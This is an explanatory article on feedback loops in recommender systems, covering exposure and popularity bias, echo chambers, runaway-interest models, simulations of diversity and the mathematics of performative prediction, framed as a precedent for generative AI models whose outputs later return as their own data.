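# Recommender-system feedback loops as a precedent for AI models that change the world they are deployed in

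## How a deployed recommender changes its own data

A recommender system is software that picks a few items from a very large stock to show a particular user. Recommenders order the posts in a social-media feed, the videos on TikTok and the products on a shop's front page. They use records of past behaviour such as clicks, likes, purchases and viewing time. The recommender partly shapes these records, because users can't click on a video they never see. This creates a *feedback loop*, in which a system's outputs change the data or inputs it later receives. Researchers have studied such loops in recommenders for more than a decade. Generative models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now raise a similar problem because people publish the models' text and code, which the models later train on or read.

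### Score, show, log, retrain

*An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly typical case, the LinkedIn feed, which serves 1.2 billion members. When a member opens the feed, retrieval programs gather candidate posts from several sources. A ranking model then takes about 512 candidates and estimates how likely the member is to linger on, like, comment on or share each one. The system combines these estimates into a weighted score for each post, sorts the posts by score, applies some business rules and displays the result. It logs which posts it displayed and what the member did with them, and the ranking model trains on the new records every day.

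A recommender's *corpus* is the full set of items it can draw on. *Exposure* means that the system showed an item to a user, and without it there is no reaction to record. A dataset's *logging policy* is the system that chose what to show while the data was being collected.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a large Chinese short-video platform whose recommender narrows billions of videos to several million candidates and sends 10 to 20 of them to the phone at a time. A typical user's feed contains about 400 videos a day, so each day the platform can record that user's reactions to only a tiny fraction of its videos. The cycle of showing items and training on the reactions can also repeat much faster than once a day. *TAGR* (2026) describes a live-stream advertising system at Kuaishou, a video company, that trains continually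 on incoming reactions and periodically copies the updated model to the machines serving more than 400 million daily users.

Developers check a new ranking model in two ways before they rely on it. *Offline evaluation* means scoring the model on data already collected, without showing its outputs to anyone. An *A/B test* is a live experiment that assigns users at random to two versions of a system. Industrial teams expect a model to pass both, according to *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (2025). Random assignment lets the experimenters attribute a difference in behaviour to the change they made, though, as Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI coevolution*, caution, the finding may not hold outside the conditions of the experiment. In LinkedIn's A/B test, members who got the new ranker spent 2.10% more time on the feed, and they liked, commented and reshared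 3.52% more often. Those figures leave out the new ranker's daily training, so they describe it without part of the loop it would normally run in. (Early trials with daily training, on a small share of traffic, showed further gains.)

The loop closes in three places: in the log, among the users, and among the people who supply the items.

### What the log leaves out

A user who does not click on an item may not be interested in it, or may never have known it existed. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, call the resulting distortion exposure bias, and note that some researchers prefer the name "previous model bias", because an earlier recommender helped decide what users could react to. Users also find items by searching and browsing, as *Recommender Systems* (2023) points out, but the production system remains a major source of bias in the data it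 collects. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, describe the same problem in lending, where a lender learns about repayment only from the people who got a loan.

Luo and colleagues' field experiment shows how much a log can omit. For one week in 2022, the platform tried to reduce late-night viewing by promoting short videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to sleep. For a randomly chosen tenth of its users, it added a small bonus to these videos' ranking scores, only between 1 and 5 a.m. and until the user had received one reminder. Late-night use instead rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and the effect outlasted the campaign by several weeks.

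Luo and colleagues' explanation for the rise in use is that the recommender had rarely shown celebrity material to some users who would have enjoyed it, so it had collected too few reactions to correct its estimate of their interest. The campaign supplied those reactions, and later feeds carried more of the same material. Random assignment makes the rise itself hard to dispute. The explanation is less certain, since the researchers inferred it from changes in what the feeds contained and how users responded, but it fits a boost that ended after a single showing and still had an effect weeks later.

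### Two equal videos

The log can turn chance differences in clicks into a lasting ranking. Suppose videos A and B are equally good, and each has a 10% chance of a click every time someone sees it. The platform shows each video 100 times, and A gets 12 clicks while B gets 8. Two identical videos will differ by at least four clicks about 40% of the time.

The ranker now orders videos by total clicks and gives A 180 of the next 200 showings and B the other 20. At a 10% click rate, A would get about 18 more clicks and B about 2.

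| | Showings (A / B) | Total clicks (A / B) | Clicks per showing (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first 200 showings | 100 / 100 | 12 / 8 | 12% / 8% |
| After one round at 180 to 20 | 280 / 120 | 30 / 10 | 10.7% / 8.3% |
| After ten rounds at 180 to 20 | 1,900 / 300 | 192 / 28 | 10.1% / 9.3% |

A's total clicks grow from one and a half times B's to three times, then to almost seven times. The ratio is approaching nine because the ranker shows A nine times as often as B. The ranking has locked in A's accidental early lead, even though users' tastes never changed and no one made an error after the first round.

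Dividing clicks by showings helps because the gap in the last column shrinks, but it shrinks only because B still gets some showings. If the ranker had dropped B after the first round, B's recorded rate would have stayed at 8% permanently while A's settled near 10%, and even a ranking by rate would have kept wrongly placing A above B. This is why engineers use *exploration*, deliberately showing items whose appeal is uncertain in order to learn about them.

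*Popularity bias* is the tendency to show already popular items more often than their quality or users' tastes warrant. *A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2023) observes that there is no reason to expect even demand, and a loop that carries a very good video to more people is working as it should. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) identifies the problem as telling popularity that comes from quality apart from popularity that the system itself produced. An engineer who has only the totals of 30 and 10 cannot do this, because a video three times as good as its rival could have produced the same totals.

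The same problem affects offline evaluation. A developer might test two new rankers on the log of the second round, which has 18 clicks on A and 2 on B. A ranker that always puts A first would match 18 of the 20 clicks, and one that always puts B first would match 2, even though the two would do equally well with real users. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) warns researchers about testing algorithms on data that earlier recommendations have shaped.

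### Users and suppliers react

The example deliberately kept users' tastes fixed. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) separates loops that come from unbalanced training data from loops that come from changing preferences, and a platform can have either without the other. The popular terms for changes on the user's side are often confused, so this section follows the distinction in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019). A *filter bubble* is a narrowing of what a user sees, caused by the system's selection, and it can last for years without changing the user's mind. An *echo chamber* is the strengthening of a user's interest or opinion by repeated exposure to the same kind of content.

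*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) includes a model of how an echo chamber might form. A user's opinion lies between 0 and 1, and each recommendation moves it a fixed fraction of the way towards the content's position. The recommender shows content at position 1 to anyone above 0.5 and content at position 0 to everyone else. If each recommendation closes one tenth of the gap, two users who start at 0.55 and 0.45 reach about 0.84 and 0.16 after ten recommendations. A loop that drives interests or exposure towards extremes, instead of settling, is called a *degenerate feedback loop*. This result follows directly from the assumption that exposure pulls opinion, and it would take field experiments to find out whether real people's opinions move this way.

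Users can also leave. Pagan and colleagues cite speech-recognition products that work worse for non-native speakers. If those speakers give up, the product stops receiving their speech, and its developers may not notice the problem, since the remaining users are the ones it serves well.

Suppliers also respond to exposure. *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*, by Hu, Huang and Zhang, analyses a 2022 experiment in which a short-video platform boosted a random group of creators. Small creators, those with fewer than a thousand followers, received about 266% more exposure than their counterparts in the control group but made only 5.87% more videos, of no worse quality. In a second experiment, the platform removed half of small creators' videos from the pool of candidates. Average watching time rose by 0.33%, although it fell among the most active viewers. A manager who considered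 only the average would therefore cut the exposure that encourages small creators to make videos.

*Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (2022) cites press reports that, after Facebook changed its main feed in 2018, the head of BuzzFeed complained that the change boosted junk and divisive content, and that negative political messaging increased in Poland. These reports have no control group, so they are weaker evidence than the video experiment. But that experiment counted videos, which reveals little about their content, while the reports concern a more important change, in which people make different kinds of content because the ranking rewards it.

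More accurate recommendations do not necessarily keep creators from quitting. De Pasquale and colleagues imagine two groups of 100 users each who like a mainstream creator and a group of 10 who like a niche one. A recommender with perfect knowledge recommends each user's favourite, so the niche creator gets 10 of 210 showings, or under 5%. In this model, creators with much less than a tenth of the exposure almost always quit. Once the niche creator leaves, the value of the small group's best option drops from 0.9 to 0.2, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

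### The generative counterpart

Suppose a programmer asks a coding model for a function that reads dates, and pastes the answer into a public repository. An AI developer may then collect that repository, among millions of others, to train a new model. Or another programmer may ask a coding assistant to fix a bug in the repository, and the assistant will then have the function in its context.

In the *training route*, a system's earlier outputs, or reactions to them, return as training data. In the *input route*, earlier outputs return as material the system reads while working, which can happen even if nobody retrains the system. Pagan and colleagues draw a similar distinction, for decision systems in general, between loops that change a model's training data and loops that change its input features.

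Recommenders have both routes. At LinkedIn, the training route is the model's daily training. The other route is the ranker's input, which includes each post's popularity and up to 1,000 of the posts that the member most recently saw, along with what the member did. If LinkedIn froze the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) tonight, the popularity counts and viewing histories would still be different tomorrow, partly because of what the model promoted today. Hertel and colleagues found that popularity signals remained crucial to the ranker's accuracy.

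Generative models influence later training data less directly than recommenders do. LinkedIn logs its members' reactions automatically, but a chatbot's text gets back into training data only if someone publishes it and someone else collects it. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) notes that much model output never reaches the internet, and that people select what they post. The text that does return is mixed with other material. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) finds, in a theoretical analysis, that a relatively small amount of real data can stabilise repeated training even when machine-made data is abundant. Even so, *Performative Prediction* (2023) treats recommenders and generative models as cases of one theory, about predictions that change the data people later use to judge them.

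*Environment drift* is change over time in the inputs and conditions that a deployed system meets. The relevant drift here is the part that the system's own outputs cause. It makes pre-release tests less reliable, because they can sample only the world before release. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) states that once users adapt to a chatbot, the model has become part of the process that generates the data, and a benchmark score no longer estimates performance in use. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) cites work on feedback loops that become visible only after people have used a system for some time.

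These examples don't establish that the errors are large. The two videos show that a test can mislead, and the sleep reminders show that something important was missing from a real log, but a developer deciding whether to trust a score needs to know how far off it is likely to be, and in which direction. Recommenders have been through many rounds of release, logging and retraining, with live experiments along the way. The open questions are whether their record shows how far tests on the world before release mislead about the world after it, and whether the answer also holds for models that write.

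## Models and simulations of loops that run away

The error in a test on old data depends partly on how the feedback loop changes users' interests after release. If their interests shift a little and then settle, the old data will be slightly wrong, but if they keep moving, a correction that works at launch will soon stop working. Jiang and colleagues at DeepMind worked out conditions under which interests keep moving. Later simulations often start from their result, but it rests on an assumption about people that other researchers have good reason to question.

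### Interest as a moving quantity

In the model of Jiang and colleagues, a number μ measures a user's interest in each item, which may be a single video or a whole category, such as sports news. A large positive μ means strong interest, and a large negative μ means strong dislike. At each step the recommender shows a few items and the user clicks on some of them, which can change both the user's interests and the recommender's estimates.

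The researchers call a user's interests *weakly degenerate* if their distance from the starting point eventually exceeds any given limit, even if they come back in between. Interests are *strongly degenerate* if the distance eventually stays above any given limit. In symbols, where ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ is the distance between the interests at step t and at the start, weak degeneracy means lim sup ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = ∞ and strong degeneracy means lim ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = ∞, in both cases with probability 1. Real interest presumably has a ceiling, but the results carry over to a scale with two ends, where degeneracy means getting arbitrarily close to one of them.

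Jiang and colleagues study the echo chamber separately from the filter bubble by first imagining a recommender with only one item, which it shows forever. Any change in the user's interest must then come from how the user reacts to repetition. They then add other items and examine how the recommender's selection speeds up or slows down the change. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* gives an example in which the two effects combine. A recommender keeps showing objectionable videos to someone who responds to them, until it shows little else and the user starts to seek such videos out.

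With a single item on permanent show, interest changes according to

μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + f(μₜ, ξₜ)

where ξₜ is fresh random noise at each step and f is the rule that turns the current interest and the noise into a change. Let F(μ, 0) be the probability that the change is zero or negative when interest stands at μ. The first theorem requires some threshold. At or above the threshold there must always be a chance that interest rises, so F(μ, 0) < 1. At or below it there must always be a chance that interest falls, so F(μ, 0) > 0. (F must also be continuous at zero change, which is a technical condition.) Interest is then weakly degenerate. The proof considers a band of any width, say from −10 to 10. The chance of leaving the band within a certain number of steps never drops below some positive minimum, so with unlimited attempts interest is certain to get out.

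We learn little from weak degeneracy because this condition is so easy to meet. Even a user who likes an item less after every click and more each time they ignore it meets the condition, because every possible lucky streak eventually occurs in unlimited time, though the wait for a large excursion could be longer than the age of the universe.

The second theorem is closer to what people usually mean by a runaway loop. It keeps the earlier conditions and adds two more. Each change in interest must be smaller than some fixed size, and the average change, f̄(μ), must be outward at both extremes, so that for some positive constant ε, f̄(μ) > ε when interest is high enough and f̄(μ) < −ε when it is low enough. Interest then goes to plus or minus infinity with probability 1. Near the middle, noise can move it in either direction. Far enough out, the average change outweighs the noise more often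 than not, so interest may never return to the middle. If it does return, it moves out again, and eventually it moves out without returning.

The simplest version has no noise. Each showing multiplies the interest by 1 + k and adds a constant b:

μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b

If b is 0, interest starts at 1 and k is 0.1, interest grows by a tenth at each showing and reaches about 6.7 after 20 steps and 117 after 50. If k is −0.1, it shrinks to about 0.12 after 20 steps. A user who starts at −1 with k at 0.1 reaches about −6.7 after 20 steps, so the same rule deepens both likes and dislikes. For any b, interest settles at −b/k if k is between −2 and 0. If k is above 0, interest grows exponentially unless it starts exactly at −b/k. If k is below −2, it swings from side to side, more widely each time. Whether the loop runs away therefore depends mainly on whether k is positive, which is a fact about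 people that cannot be derived from the mathematics.

### Accuracy, exploration and new items

If k is positive for at least some items, a more accurate recommender can make the user's interests drift faster. The items in which the user's interest grows fastest eventually become the user's favourites, so a system that identifies the favourites exactly and always shows them is also showing those fast-growing items. Jiang and colleagues call this the surfacing assumption. A less accurate system would sometimes show other items, and the user's interests would usually drift more slowly.

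However, a recommender does not always find the items in which interest would grow fastest. Suppose a user's interest in item X starts at 1 and grows by 5% per showing, while interest in item Y starts at 0.5 and grows by 10%. Y would overtake X after 15 showings each, but a recommender that always shows the current favourite will only ever show X. With a little exploration, the recommender also shows Y, and interest in Y then runs away faster than interest in X would have, which speeds up degeneration. Much more exploration slows degeneration, because it spreads the showings over so many items that none of them gets much reinforcement.

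Jiang and colleagues checked this reasoning in a simulation with one user and 100 items, in which the recommender showed five items per step for 5,000 steps. The user's starting interest in each item was a random number between −1 and 1. The probability of a click rose with interest, from 50% at an interest of 0 to about 73% at 1. Each item also had its own step size, a random number between −0.01 and 0.01. A click added the step to the user's interest in the item, and a showing without a click subtracted it. The team compared five recommenders, listed here from the fastest degeneration to the slowest:

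1. The Optimal Oracle knows every item's step size and shows the five items with the largest.
2. The Oracle knows the user's exact current interests and shows the five highest.
3. Thompson sampling keeps a range of plausible click rates for each item, draws one value at random from each range and shows the items with the five highest draws.
4. The upper confidence bound method, or UCB, adds a bonus to each item's average click rate, which is larger for items it has rarely shown. It always shows brand-new items first.
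5. The random recommender picks any five items.

Except under random recommendation, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five items. Under the researchers' rule, interest runs away only for items whose step is positive, which is about half of them, although the researchers state that it does so for every item. Where the step is negative, a click lowers interest and a missed click raises it, so interest hovers around zero. Although this half of the catalogue was stable, the recommenders that aimed for clicks still ended up on the other half, because click rates keep rising there.

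In longer runs, the team added random error to the Oracle's knowledge. A small error sped up degeneration, but increasing the error further steadily slowed it, as the example of X and Y would suggest. Catalogue size had opposite effects on different systems. A larger catalogue gave the two Oracles more extreme items to find, while it kept UCB and Thompson sampling exploring for longer.

Even random recommendation degenerates eventually, because a system that has 100 items and runs forever must show some of them an unlimited number of times. The sure protection in this model is to cap how often the user sees any one item, which requires a supply of new items. A system that shows five items per step, and none of them more than ten times, needs at least t/2 items to run for t steps, so the pool must grow at least in proportion to time. If the pool grows more slowly, for example with the square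 root of time, the system will eventually exceed any fixed cap.

Adding new items isn't enough to prevent degeneration, because a recommender can keep showing the old ones. When Jiang and colleagues added five new items at every step, both Oracles still degenerated, but Thompson sampling no longer did. UCB and the random recommender had levelled off even with square-root growth. However, that simulation lasted only 10,000 steps, and under square-root growth the random recommender would keep showing its original items forever, though more and more rarely.

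How useful the remedy is in practice depends on what counts as an item. A short-video platform receives new videos far faster than anyone can watch them, so it could easily limit how often it shows each one. But if the item is a category, such as diet advice or war footage, the pool hardly grows, and a thousand new videos can all strengthen the same interest. The model treats items as independent, so it leaves out this spillover between similar videos.

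### Does exposure strengthen interest?

The second theorem applies only if repeated exposure makes strong interests more extreme. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) reviews the psychological research on this and describes effects that work in different directions.

The *mere-exposure effect* is people's tendency to like what they have seen more often. In one experiment, people repeatedly saw pictures of invented products, and each extra viewing raised their rating of the products' proportions by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the gain was only 0.03 points. *Hedonic adaptation* is the return of enjoyment to its usual level. Listeners' ratings of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into it, and people's happiness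 with a painting fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings. *Operant conditioning* depends on surprise. Someone who expects to hate a sports video may come to like sport more if the video is better than expected, or dislike it more if the video is worse.

These experiments were short, and hearing a minute of one song is very different from watching a video feed for a year. But they make it hard to defend a model in which k is positive for every user and every kind of content. They also show that liking can rise and fall with exposure to the kinds of material recommenders handle, such as advertisements, music and pictures.

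In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, Dean and Morgenstern (2022) show that reinforcement can cause trouble even when it is limited. They represent a user's taste and each item as arrows of equal length. The user's affinity for an item depends on the angle between the two arrows, from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for the exact opposite. When users see an item, their arrow turns towards it if they like it and away if they dislike it. Taste can't grow without limit in this model, but it can converge on whatever the recommender keeps showing. For example, if the step size is 0.1, a user who starts with an affinity of 0.5 for an item reaches about 0.97 after seeing it 20 times in a row.

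In this model, a system can keep recommending one item that the user mildly likes and still do almost as well as a perfect system. Its total shortfall in affinity stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. High ratings would therefore be poor evidence that the system had learned the user's original taste. Dean and Morgenstern also describe "mode collapse", in which users with different tastes are all drawn to the same nearby item and their tastes converge.

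They propose choosing items at random from a carefully weighted mix. Suppose a user's taste lies midway between two fairly similar kinds of film. Showing only one kind moves the user's taste towards it, but if the system picks between them at random with equal probability, the two effects can roughly cancel out. The proof assumes that users become less sensitive to each new recommendation over time, and that the platform knows or can work out their original taste.

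*Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, 2020) models how users get bored with repeated items. Each showing of an item adds to the user's satiation, which fades while the item rests. Enjoyment equals a base value minus a multiple of the satiation. With a base value of 3, a multiplier of 3 and half of the satiation fading at each step, four showings in a row give enjoyment of 3, 1.5, 0.75 and about 0.38. After three steps of rest, enjoyment is back to about 2.6.

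If all items have the same base value and users tire of them at the same rate, a recommender that always shows whatever the user would enjoy most at that moment shows every item in the catalogue in turn. Liu and colleagues prove that this is also the best plan over any length of time. The Oracle in the DeepMind simulation followed the same greedy rule but narrowed to a handful of items. The two models differ only in how they assume users respond to repetition.

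But satiation doesn't guarantee variety. If one item still beats the others when the user is tired of it, the greedy rule will keep showing it, although the user might get more enjoyment overall from a break. A platform would need to know how quickly people tire of different things, and how quickly they recover, to predict whether its own loop would lead to variety or repetition.

Curmei and colleagues suggest using simulations to check whether a user model is plausible. They argue that a model in which people end up consuming a single type of content almost all the time is unlikely to match real observations. They offer their own formulas as illustrations of a method and do not claim that these will fit data from real recommenders.

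### Many users and one set of data

The models so far follow one user at a time. Real recommenders learn about each user from everyone else's behaviour, so users can affect one another through the data even if their tastes never change. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* isolates this effect by simulating 100 users with fixed tastes, which rules out an echo chamber.

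Ten new items arrived in each round, and each user chose one based on a fairly accurate idea of what they would like and the item's position in the recommended list. The researchers compared four realistic recommenders with a random one and an ideal one based on users' true tastes. The realistic ones relied on popularity, on matching items' attributes to users, on friends' choices, or on *matrix factorization*, a method that finds patterns in who chose what. The researchers trained each system once, halfway through, in one version and retrained it every round for 90 rounds in the other.

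They measured how similar users became by pairing each user with their nearest neighbour and dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number that either had chosen. Two users with ten items each and five in common would score 5/15, or 0.33. People with similar tastes should often choose the same things, so the researchers compared each score with the overlap under ideal recommendations.

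When the systems were trained only once, users became slightly more alike than the ideal and then returned to it. With retraining every round, all four realistic systems pushed the overlap above the ideal, and it kept growing without a matching gain in how much users enjoyed their choices. The theory of performative prediction addresses whether repeated retraining eventually settles. The users who benefited least from the recommendations were generally those who had become most like their neighbours, a pattern that an average over all users would hide.

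Everything about the users stayed the same whether the recommender was trained once or many times, so the extra similarity must have come from the loop through the data. The comparison also shows why a brief trial of a new recommender could look harmless. In a preliminary test, the researchers reweighted the recorded choices to correct for the recommender's influence, which reduced the excess similarity and increased enjoyment.

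In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020), Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues simulated a feedback loop, starting from about a million real film ratings by 6,040 users of MovieLens, a film-recommendation site. In each of 20 rounds, they trained a recommender, gave every user a list of films, simulated which films each user accepted, and added invented ratings for those films to the data. With all three algorithms they tested, the average popularity of the recommended films rose from round to round, and the lists covered less of the catalogue.

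Their algebra explains the rise in popularity. Suppose the data contain 1,000 ratings, and the recommender adds 100 more for films that are on average 20 points more popular. The average popularity of the data rises by about 1.8 points, and the next round of recommendations starts from that higher average. They assume that recommended films are always more popular, on average, than the films in the data. That was true of the algorithms in the simulation, but it would need to be measured on a real platform.

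The simulated loop moved women's profiles further from their original mix of genres than it moved men's. Women had supplied only about a quarter of the ratings, so the recommendations mostly reflected men's viewing, and women's records came to resemble it. Mansoury and colleagues describe this as a change in recorded taste, not in what the users like. Even the recorded change is partly a result of the simulation's design, because simulated users accepted films based only on their position in the list, so someone who had never liked war films was as likely to accept one at the top as a fan was.

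Noordeh, Levin and colleagues (2020), in *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems*, went further and assumed that users accept every recommendation and give exactly the rating that the system predicted. They measured variety by how much the recommended films differed in their descriptive tags. The average difference fell by about 7%, from 6.75 to 6.30, over ten rounds that added a total of 1,000 films per user. The researchers describe the fall as a seven-standard-deviation effect, but that figure reflects only the random variation inside the simulation, and doesn't account for the possibility that real users might turn down a tenth film of the same kind.

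### Diversity compared at one date and over time

Researchers have disagreed about whether recommenders broaden or narrow what each person consumes. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the disagreement comes from how researchers make the comparison. Their simulation is more realistic than earlier ones in several ways, such as using purchases and plays instead of ratings. Its users can also ignore the recommender.

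The *adoption rate* is the probability that a simulated user takes their next item from the recommender's list of 20. Otherwise the user chooses independently, from a set made up of 40% generally popular items, 40% of the user's own past favourites and 20% unfamiliar items. The team tested adoption rates of 0, 20, 50, 80 and 100% with eight different recommenders, and repeated each combination five times. Each simulation covered two years, day by day, and copied the number of items that each real user had bought or played on each day. At the end of every simulated month, the program retrained the recommender on the choices that users had made so far. (From the second year on, it dropped choices more than 12 months old, apart from the original training data.)

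The starting data were the Amazon purchase histories of 1,021 people, covering 1,448 kinds of product, and the listening histories of 366 users of Last.fm, a music service, covering 9,254 artists. The team measured diversity with the *Gini coefficient*, a measure of inequality, so a higher coefficient means less diversity. A user who divides their purchases equally among the products they buy has a coefficient of 0, while one who almost always buys coffee, and buys a few other things once each, has a coefficient much closer to 1.

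The team first compared diversity across adoption rates at the end of the two years. On Last.fm, users who followed more recommendations listened to clearly more diverse music. On Amazon the difference was small, and with some recommenders diversity fell slightly at moderate adoption rates. From these final figures alone, a reader might conclude that following recommendations makes people's consumption more varied.

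Barlacchi and colleagues also followed each adoption rate from month to month and found that individual diversity fell throughout the two years at every rate, in both datasets. Users who usually follow recommendations can still end up more diverse than those who rarely do. For example, suppose the average coefficient (higher means less diverse) rises from 0.50 to 0.60 among users who rarely follow recommendations, and from 0.40 to 0.50 among those who usually do. The second group is still more diverse at the end, but both groups are less diverse than they were. In the simulation, the adoption rate mainly changed the level at which users started and had little effect on the trend.

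The same team had earlier drawn the opposite conclusion. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) reported that the feedback loop increases individual diversity. It used only Amazon data and based this conclusion on a comparison between adoption rates at the end of the simulation. The differences came almost entirely from medium and heavy buyers. The lightest tenth of buyers hardly changed, probably because the recommenders had too little data on them to influence them much.

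The effect on total demand depended heavily on the recommender and the market. On Amazon, a recommender called SpectralCF raised the Gini coefficient of all purchases combined from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. Coffee, the most popular item in one example, sold 36% more at an adoption rate of 80% than at 20%, while sales of electrical outlets fell by 86%. On Last.fm, total demand changed much less, and full adoption of one simple recommender, which suggests items similar to a user's past choices, made total demand more diverse. Concentration grew more slowly over time, which suggests that it was approaching a ceiling, unlike the endless growth in the second theorem.

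Recommendations can't be the only cause of the fall in individual diversity, because diversity also fell at an adoption rate of zero, where nobody follows a recommendation. The rule for independent choices is a likely cause, since it relies largely on popular items and past favourites and so contains a loop of its own. Longer purchase histories may also raise the coefficient by themselves. Someone who has bought five products once each has a coefficient of 0, and the first repeat purchase raises it.

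The coefficient also measures how evenly people divide their attention, which is different from how widely they explore. Someone who listens equally to two artists would count as more diverse than someone who plays one favourite constantly and samples 50 others. Barlacchi and colleagues found that SpectralCF made individual listening on Last.fm more even mainly by redistributing it among artists people already played.

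A simulation can show that a set of assumptions is enough to produce an effect, but not that real users fit those assumptions. In the 2025 version of their paper, Barlacchi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users have no sensitivity to price, no brand loyalty and no taste for novelty, and they call for checks against long-term observations or experiments. They also cite earlier work in which switching from one standard choice model to another significantly changed the predicted diversity. If the simulated shoppers grew tired of repeats, as users do in the satiation model of Liu and colleagues, their choices might become more diverse from month to month under the same recommender.

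## Performative prediction: the mathematics of models that move their data

Each simulation described so far assumes a particular rule for how people respond to recommendations, and a different rule often gives a different result. In the theory of *performative prediction*, researchers try to prove results about repeated retraining without settling on one rule. A prediction is performative if it changes the outcomes or data that people later use to judge it. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, trace the word to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is one that does something, such as "I apologize." A traffic app that predicts a fast route can fill that route with cars. A bank that predicts a default may charge the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely.

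### Two meanings of a good model

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) write θ for a model's weights, or parameters, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that the world produces while that model is in use. For a feed ranker, D(θ) would describe the log that ranker generates. The function D, which takes a model and returns a distribution, is the *distribution map*. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ.

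A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ does on a piece of data z. The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data it induces:

PR(θ) = E ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ)

Here θ appears twice, once as the model under test and once as a cause of the test data. This gives two meanings of a good model. A model has *performative optimality* if its performative risk is the lowest of all, when each model faces the data that it would itself induce. It has *performative stability* if no other model has a lower loss on the data that this one induces, so retraining on those data would leave it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues call the usual practice of retraining *repeated risk minimization*. At each round the developer picks the model with the lowest loss on the data from the previous round:

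θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes E ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θₜ)

A developer can check stability with data from a single model. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the developer would need to know much more to certify optimality, namely how every other possible model would perform on the data its own deployment would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Before each toss, a forecaster sees a signal X, which is 1 or −1, and puts the chance of heads at ½ + θX. The true chance is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the signal's real effect and ε is the strength of the forecast's effect on the coin. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0.

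Let μ and ε both be 0.2. A forecaster who starts with θ = 0 always predicts a 50% chance of heads, but heads comes up 70% of the time when X is 1. Retraining therefore gives θ = 0.2. Deploying that model raises the true chance to 74%, so the next round gives 0.24, then 0.248, and the sequence approaches 0.25. This limit is the stable model, μ/(1 − ε). The optimal model is μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.333.

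| θ | Forecast when X = 1 | True chance once deployed | Loss on data from before release | Loss on its own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (first retraining) | 70% | 74% | 0.210 | 0.194 |
| 0.25 (stable) | 75% | 75% | 0.2125 | 0.1875 |
| 0.333 (optimal) | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.228 | 0.183 |

The last two columns rank the three models in opposite orders. A developer who relied on an offline evaluation with data from before release would pick the model that does worst after release. The evaluation's error also differs from model to model, so the developer could not fix it by subtracting the same amount from every score.

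The optimal model's forecasts are further from the truth than those of the other two models. It forecasts 83.3% when the real chance is 76.7%, and this error adds about 0.004 to its loss. But its exaggerated forecasts also make the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, which lowers its loss by about 0.009 compared with the stable model. If the developer deployed the optimal model and then kept retraining it, the parameter would fall to 0.267, then 0.253, and return to 0.25.

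A forecaster does not always gain by steering the outcome. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a travel-time forecast that partly defeats itself, because drivers avoid a route when the app predicts a long trip. Suppose that a trip normally takes 30 minutes, that rain adds 10, and that each forecast minute above 30 keeps enough drivers away to shorten the trip by a quarter of a minute. A forecast of 38 minutes for rainy days is then exactly right. It is both stable and optimal, since this simple example has no randomness that the forecaster could reduce by steering.

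### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the world responds weakly enough and the loss has the right shape. The distribution map must be *ε-sensitive*, meaning that changing the parameters by some distance moves the data by at most ε times that distance. They measure this movement by the *earth mover's distance*, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other if each were a heap of soil. The loss must be *smooth*, meaning that its slope changes by at most a constant L times any change in the parameters or the data. It must also be *strongly convex*, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl, with curvature at least γ everywhere.

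If ε < γ/L, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. Each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εL/γ. To see why, suppose two models differ by one unit. Their data then differ by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εL. Since the loss has curvature γ, its lowest point moves by at most εL/γ. For the coin, L and γ are both 2, so the distance to the stable model shrinks to a fifth each round, from 0.25 to 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002.

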